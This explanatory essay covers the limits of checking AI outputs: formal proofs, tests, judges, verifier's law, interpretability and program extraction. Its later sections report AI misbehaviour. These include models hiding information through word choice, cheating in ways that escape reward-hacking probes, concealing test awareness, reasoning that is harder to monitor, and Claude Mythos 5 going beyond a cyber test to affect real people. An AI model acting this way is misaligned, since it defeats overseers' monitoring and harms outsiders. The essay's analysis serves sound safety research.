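Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs can't guarantee what happens outside a computer. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its guarantee covered only the design of the onboard software, not the landing, and a short circuit could still have made the software fail. Dickson adds that a proof about the world would need detailed data about starting conditions and would hold for a short time at best.

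Omohundro answers that physicists already know the exact laws behind everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and rules for safe design. But the laws are less useful than this suggests, because nobody can calculate from particle physics alone how water freezes under high pressure. Engineers instead use approximations that fit their experiments and add safety margins.

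He mainly wants proofs that software, chips and cryptography resist attack, and this narrower aim is easier to defend because people design those systems themselves. It is much harder to prove that a program won't harm anything else. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database, and no specification describes every system on the internet, let alone every living thing.

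*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the plan that Hatfield-Dodds criticised, places three components between an AI and the world. A *world model* predicts what each proposed action would cause, a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* uses the world model to check whether the action meets the specification.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds by one of the plan's supporters, grants that every model differs from reality but argues that a model can be vague and still be right. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The model needs to allow for everything that could really happen, and it can allow for more.

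In the earlier drug pump example, a worn valve let through 0.15 ml at each step instead of 0.1 ml. A more cautious model could use an upper bound of 0.16 ml per step. To stay below 10 ml an hour, the code could then allow only 62 steps an hour, since 62 × 0.16 = 9.92. This keeps the patient safe even with the worn valve, but limits a healthy pump to 6.2 ml an hour. If the valve breaks completely, the proof again fails to guarantee the patient's safety.

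For such cases, the reply also adds a monitor that compares the model's predictions with sensor readings and switches to a simpler backup system when they disagree. The verifier can then prove that the backup could still take over safely after the next step or two, and repeat this as the plan proceeds, instead of proving that the AI's whole plan is safe.

This approach suits the pump, because only one number matters, a sensor can measure it, and stopping is usually safe. A DNA synthesis machine has none of these advantages. Any realistic model of what an unfamiliar piece of DNA might do would have to allow for disaster, so the verifier would reject everything, and a monitor couldn't undo the release of a virus. The plan's supporters claim only that it deserves serious investment, and they have a good case for machines like the pump. Dickson's objection still stands for the most dangerous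 applications.

### What different checks guarantee

People use the word "verified" for everything from a machine-checked proof to a second opinion from a chatbot.

| Checker | What acceptance guarantees | A task it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The output meets the formal specification in every case it covers, if the trusted base is right | Showing that a library never crashes |
| Exhaustive test | The program gave the right result on every possible input | A function of one character |
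| Sample of tests | The program gave the right result on the tested inputs | A feature of a web application |
| Simulation | The design worked in the simulated cases | Training a table-tennis robot |
| Human judge | A person found no fault | Reviewing a conference schedule |
| Model judge | Another network found no fault | Screening answers to science questions |

Exhaustive testing quickly becomes infeasible as inputs get larger. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, so testing them all takes about four seconds at a billion tests a second. At the same rate, testing a function of two such numbers would take 585 years.

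Testing a program on random inputs can still give an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail. If 3,000 random inputs produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than one input in a thousand, assuming the inputs in actual use are similar. Random testing gives little protection against a hostile generator, which could write a program that fails only when someone types a secret phrase.

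Human judges can sometimes offer a guarantee too. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser who reviews an AI-written conference schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements. The organiser can limit the chance of accepting a bad schedule, but only if the claims are definitely true or false and the organiser knows how often each check misses a fault and how often they make mistakes themselves.

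Long reviews are difficult because people make mistakes. Suppose the schedule has 50 requirements and the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks. The method rejects a schedule after one failed check, so a faultless schedule would pass all 50 with a probability of only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With fewer checks, the organiser would accept more good schedules but also more bad ones.

When the judge is a model, we can only measure how accurate it is. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers unchanged, and 84.2% of those were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. On the harder questions of the test Humanity's Last Exam, with some weaker pairs of models, accepted answers were no more likely to be correct than the rest,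 or were even less likely. People most need this kind of check on questions that are too hard for the judge, but it is least reliable there.

### Forecasts, advice, policy and research

Forecasting has an exact check, but only after the outcome is known. One common score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. But no single event can show that a forecast of 70% was wrong. If 100 events forecast at 70% each had a true chance of 60%, about 60 would happen instead of 70, and luck alone typically moves the count by about 5. Noticing the error therefore takes at least 100 forecasts. People also have to decide whether to rely on a forecast about 2050 long before anyone can score it.

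A program can check some properties of a forecast immediately, such as whether the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 100%, but a forecaster who always said 50% would pass that check.

Advice is harder to check because people see only the outcome of the choice they made. Someone who leaves a job on an AI's advice never finds out how staying would have gone. A checker could confirm the pension rules and the arithmetic in the advice, but not that leaving was wise.

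Policy raises the same problem, but for millions of people who want different things. For a new tax, a program can confirm what each household would owe if incomes stayed the same, and a simulation can estimate how people would change their behaviour. Voters have to judge whether the result is fair, and if the specification included a formal definition of fairness, they would disagree about that definition instead.

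Research mixes checkable and uncheckable parts. Other people can rerun an analysis or repeat an experiment, but they can't run a program to find out whether a question was worth asking or a surprising result deserves another year of work. Bowkis and colleagues' "fuzzy" tasks in safety research are of this kind. In all four activities, a checker can remove some mistakes, but whoever relies on the output still has to judge the rest or trust the generator.

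### Does AI improve fastest where checking is easy?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. According to Wei, the best tasks for training have answers that everyone agrees on and that a computer can check in seconds, in large numbers and with little error. Ideally, the check also ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

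Formal mathematics fits Wei's prediction very well. In less than a year, AI provers went from solving about half of PutnamBench to solving nearly all of it. Novaknown reported that a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude followed in November 2026. Ranking seems to matter less than Wei suggested, since a proof checker only accepts or rejects.

The evidence from programming is less clear. On the SusVibes tasks, the share of solutions that worked rose by about 30 percentage points between the 2025 and September 2026 results, and the share that were both working and secure rose by about 26. The gains were similar, although ordinary tests detect whether code works much more easily than whether it is secure. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, but they don't show that security improved much more slowly.

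Wei's law is also difficult to refute. It covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so any failure could mean that the task was impossible. People also measure progress mostly on tasks that are easy to check, so if AI had improved just as quickly at giving career advice, no benchmark would show it clearly.

One of Wei's examples shows how easily people can overrate a check. He says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

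Even if the law is right, premise 4 does not follow for everything that AI learns to do well, because training can produce networks that are usually right on tasks where nobody can check the individual answer. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that people can check directly from those they can check only with an answer key. A company can train a network on thousands of exam questions with known answers, but a user with a new question has no key. Amit and colleagues' first network answered 99.8% of questions correctly, but a user had no way to tell which answers were correct.

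## Would understanding the generator close the gaps?

The organiser with 8,052 seats got two rows of 4,026 because the request didn't specify a squarer layout. Suppose a perfect tool for inspecting the network had shown why it gave that answer, for instance that it tries small divisors first and stops at the first one that works. The organiser would understand the result but would still have to ask for a squarer layout, and asking for one gives 66 rows of 122 even without the tool.

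Whether people need to understand the generator to close a gap in output checking depends on what that understanding would add and whether a simpler method would do the same job.

| Gap | What knowledge of the generator could add | What can help without it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts a wrong output | A warning that the generator is looking for flaws | Repairing the kernel, or adding a verified one |
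| The specification misstates the goal | Signs that the generator understood the request differently | Someone who knows the goal tries the specification on examples |
| The specification omits a property | Hints about which mistakes to expect | Adding the property, with a test or a proof |
| Many outputs pass | The generator's leanings, including ones nobody has thought to count | A canonical output, a random choice, or a question to the user |
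| The search has side effects | A warning before the generator acts | A sandbox |
| The task has no checker | Evidence of whether the stated reasons were the real ones | Track records and expert judgement |

Understanding the generator hardly helps close the first gap once someone finds the flaw. The bug that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Patching Lean fixed it for all authors, honest or not, and required no knowledge of any network.

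A misstated goal is a mismatch between the specification and what people want, and studying the generator can't show what they want. In the invoice example, inspecting the network might show that it treats 03/04 as 4 March, but not that the company means 3 April. The accountant could discover both by looking at a few sorted invoices.

Omitted properties have caused trouble even when people could read the generator. GCC's source code is public, so anyone can look up why it deletes the write that erases a password, but programmers still lost that protection because they didn't know to look.

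Understanding the generator helps more with the last two gaps. Sandboxes have flaws, so an early warning is useful, and no alternative gives a guarantee for tasks without a checker.

### Two programs that fit one example

Tools that write programs by *symbolic synthesis* search through a small programming language using explicit rules instead of a trained network. People can read those rules, but the tools still have to choose among outputs that pass. Suppose someone types "A.L." next to "Ada Lovelace" in a spreadsheet and wants the tool to fill in the rest of the column. At least three programs fit:

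```
P1: for each word, write its first letter and a "."
P2: write the first letter of the first word and a ".",
    then the first letter of the last word and a "."
P3: write "A.L."
```

For "Alan Mathison Turing", they return A.M.T., A.T. and A.L.

An *enumerative search* tries programs from shortest to longest and returns the first one that fits the examples. In many languages that would be P3, which is useless for almost every other name. But a developer can see why the rule led to P3 and change the rule, for example by counting each character of fixed text as ten. FlashFill, which Sumit Gulwani developed at Microsoft and Excel has offered since 2013, ranks all the programs it finds that fit the examples. It places simple programs above complex ones, and programs that copy from the input above ones that write fixed text.

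A readable rule can still make an arbitrary choice that has nothing to do with what the user wants. P1 is shorter than P2 if the language has a command for "each word", but if it doesn't, P2 may be chosen instead.

The user can decide between P1 and P2 by answering a question. Nobody has to look inside the generator, so this works equally well when a neural network wrote the programs. The tool runs both programs on every name in the column. If their outputs always match, the choice makes no difference to this spreadsheet. If they differ on Turing, the tool shows A.M.T. and A.T. and asks which is right, and the answer eliminates at least one program.

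One question may not be enough. A program that writes every capital letter followed by a full stop gives the same output as P1 for Turing, but turns "John von Neumann" into J.N. where P1 gives J.v.N. Telling k behaviours apart can take log₂ k yes-or-no answers, which is 4 for 16 behaviours. For the earlier function with 56 untested characters, it can take 56 answers, one for each character.

The method also compares only the programs someone has proposed. If a network always writes programs like P2, the method will find no disagreement, though a second network or an enumerative search could produce a different program. A program that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase would give the same output as a correct one for every name in the column.

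### What researchers can see inside a network

*Interpretability* research tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internals, often its *activations*, the numbers it computes for a particular input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating these numbers into sentences. One copy of a language model receives an activation and describes it in words. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

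Researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write that down. A benchmark gives stronger evidence, because the researchers knew the right answer. They had deliberately made a model misaligned (prone to behaviour its developers would not want), and AI agents had to work out what was wrong with it. Agents that could read the descriptions outperformed the baselines, and could succeed even without the data that had caused the problem. This is probably the best published case of an internal method explaining bad behaviour, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

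The descriptions also come from an opaque network and have no sound checker. Anthropic concedes that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The training tests whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation, not whether it describes the activation accurately. In principle, the two copies could pass some of that information through word choice, like the network that hid a PIN in four primes, and a misleading description could then score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods.

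Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built *probes* to detect the signal while a model works. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations.

Suppose a probe catches 99% of cheating runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's tests, fewer than half of the alarms will be genuine, and one run in 12,500 will contain cheating the probe misses. Such a probe would be an excellent warning system, but it would not be sound. If a developer trained the model to avoid setting off the probe, the model might learn to cheat in a way the probe can't detect.

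In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an important negative result for *sparse autoencoders*, a method in which many researchers had put their hopes. Sparse autoencoders are meant to make networks readable by breaking activations down into thousands of features that people can try to label. The team tested whether these features helped to recognise requests with harmful intent. The features did worse than a simple probe that returns only a score, computed as a weighted sum of the activations, particularly on requests unlike those used in training.

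The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why it now judges its work by measurable tasks on current models. One case that influenced him was Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which Amodei also cites.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has changed direction too. It used to focus on understanding networks completely, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that people can now learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more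 valuable to study what happens inside the models, though current methods reveal only part of it.

Developers also use these methods to find out why something went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates what this reveals about the model. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice for such tests. It has since ended that practice, which protects outsiders whatever the investigation finds.

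### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

If a company could show that its model had no harmful tendencies, people would need less protection from it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It cites experience with earlier models, an analysis of the training and an assessment of the finished models. It also argues that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain situations.

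Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

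The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's whole case, so their verdict doesn't measure interpretability alone. But even with complete access to its models' weights and a team studying them, Anthropic could not convince these reviewers that it had ruled out misalignment. Someone who wants to skip a check because the generator is trustworthy can't yet get the evidence that it is. METR's main reason for considering the risk low will also weaken as models become more capable.

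### Extracting the knowledge and discarding the network

As an alternative to trusting a neural network or only checking its answers, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest extracting its learned method as code, proving that the code meets a specification, and running the code in place of the network. *Provably safe systems* argues that neural networks succeed because they learn well. Training can improve a network through many tiny adjustments to its weights, while a search through all possible Python programs has no such gradual path. But once the network has learned a method, ordinary software could carry it out just as efficiently, so the network would no longer be needed.

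The code could come from the network itself, as in vericoding, or from a second AI that uses full access to the network's weights to work out what the network does. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that the first approach might require human-level AI, which could be too late for safety.

In a December 2023 talk, Tegmark presented what he calls a toy example of the second way. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, then used an automatic tool to turn the network's method into a Python program. They proved in Dafny that this method adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

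A simplified case shows how such a tool can work. A network that adds digit by digit has to remember whether to carry. If its activations between digits fall into two groups, the tool can label them c = 0 and c = 1. It then records what the network does for all eight combinations of c and the next two digits, a and b, and looks for a formula that fits:

- the digit to write is the remainder when a + b + c is divided by 2
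- the new carry is 1 if a + b + c is at least 2, and otherwise 0

It doesn't matter if the tool misinterprets the network. The program it writes may still be right, and if it's wrong, it has no valid proof. The tool is another generator, so people don't have to trust its interpretation the way they have to trust a description of an activation.

For the same reason, extraction needs a specification, like any other use of a checker. Addition has a one-line specification, but a network that gives career advice has none, so even a perfect extraction would produce a program that people might be able to read but couldn't prove correct. Tegmark expects most of a large language model's parameters to store facts, which people could move into a separate database. A proof about the remaining program wouldn't show that those facts are true.

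In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested a tool that extracts programs from trained neural networks on 62 small tasks. It produced a correct program for 32 of them, while GPT-4, which wrote code directly, solved 30. Direct code generation has since improved greatly with vericoding, so tasks with a clear specification now have little need for extraction. Extraction is still promising for methods that a network has learned but can't write as code.

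### Checked outputs that are too long to read

People may discard the network and still have a proof they can't understand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's 13 million lines of code include about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate. During the run, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

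Understanding the network is a separate problem from understanding this proof. About five hours after finishing one part, Claude followed up on a human reviewer's remark by rereading the statements to see which of Barry Mazur's arguments the proof used. It concluded that the proof followed one from 1977, not a later one from 1978. The evidence was in the proof, so nobody had to examine Claude's weights. Someone who knew exactly how Claude found each step would still have to study the proof to learn why the theorem is true.

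Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues think the length of AI-written proofs limits their value for mathematical insight, and they want to train models to simplify the proofs. A proof checker can confirm that a shorter proof still proves the same theorem, but not that it is easier to follow. Replacing forty plain steps with one obscure command, for example, shortens a proof but may make it harder to understand.
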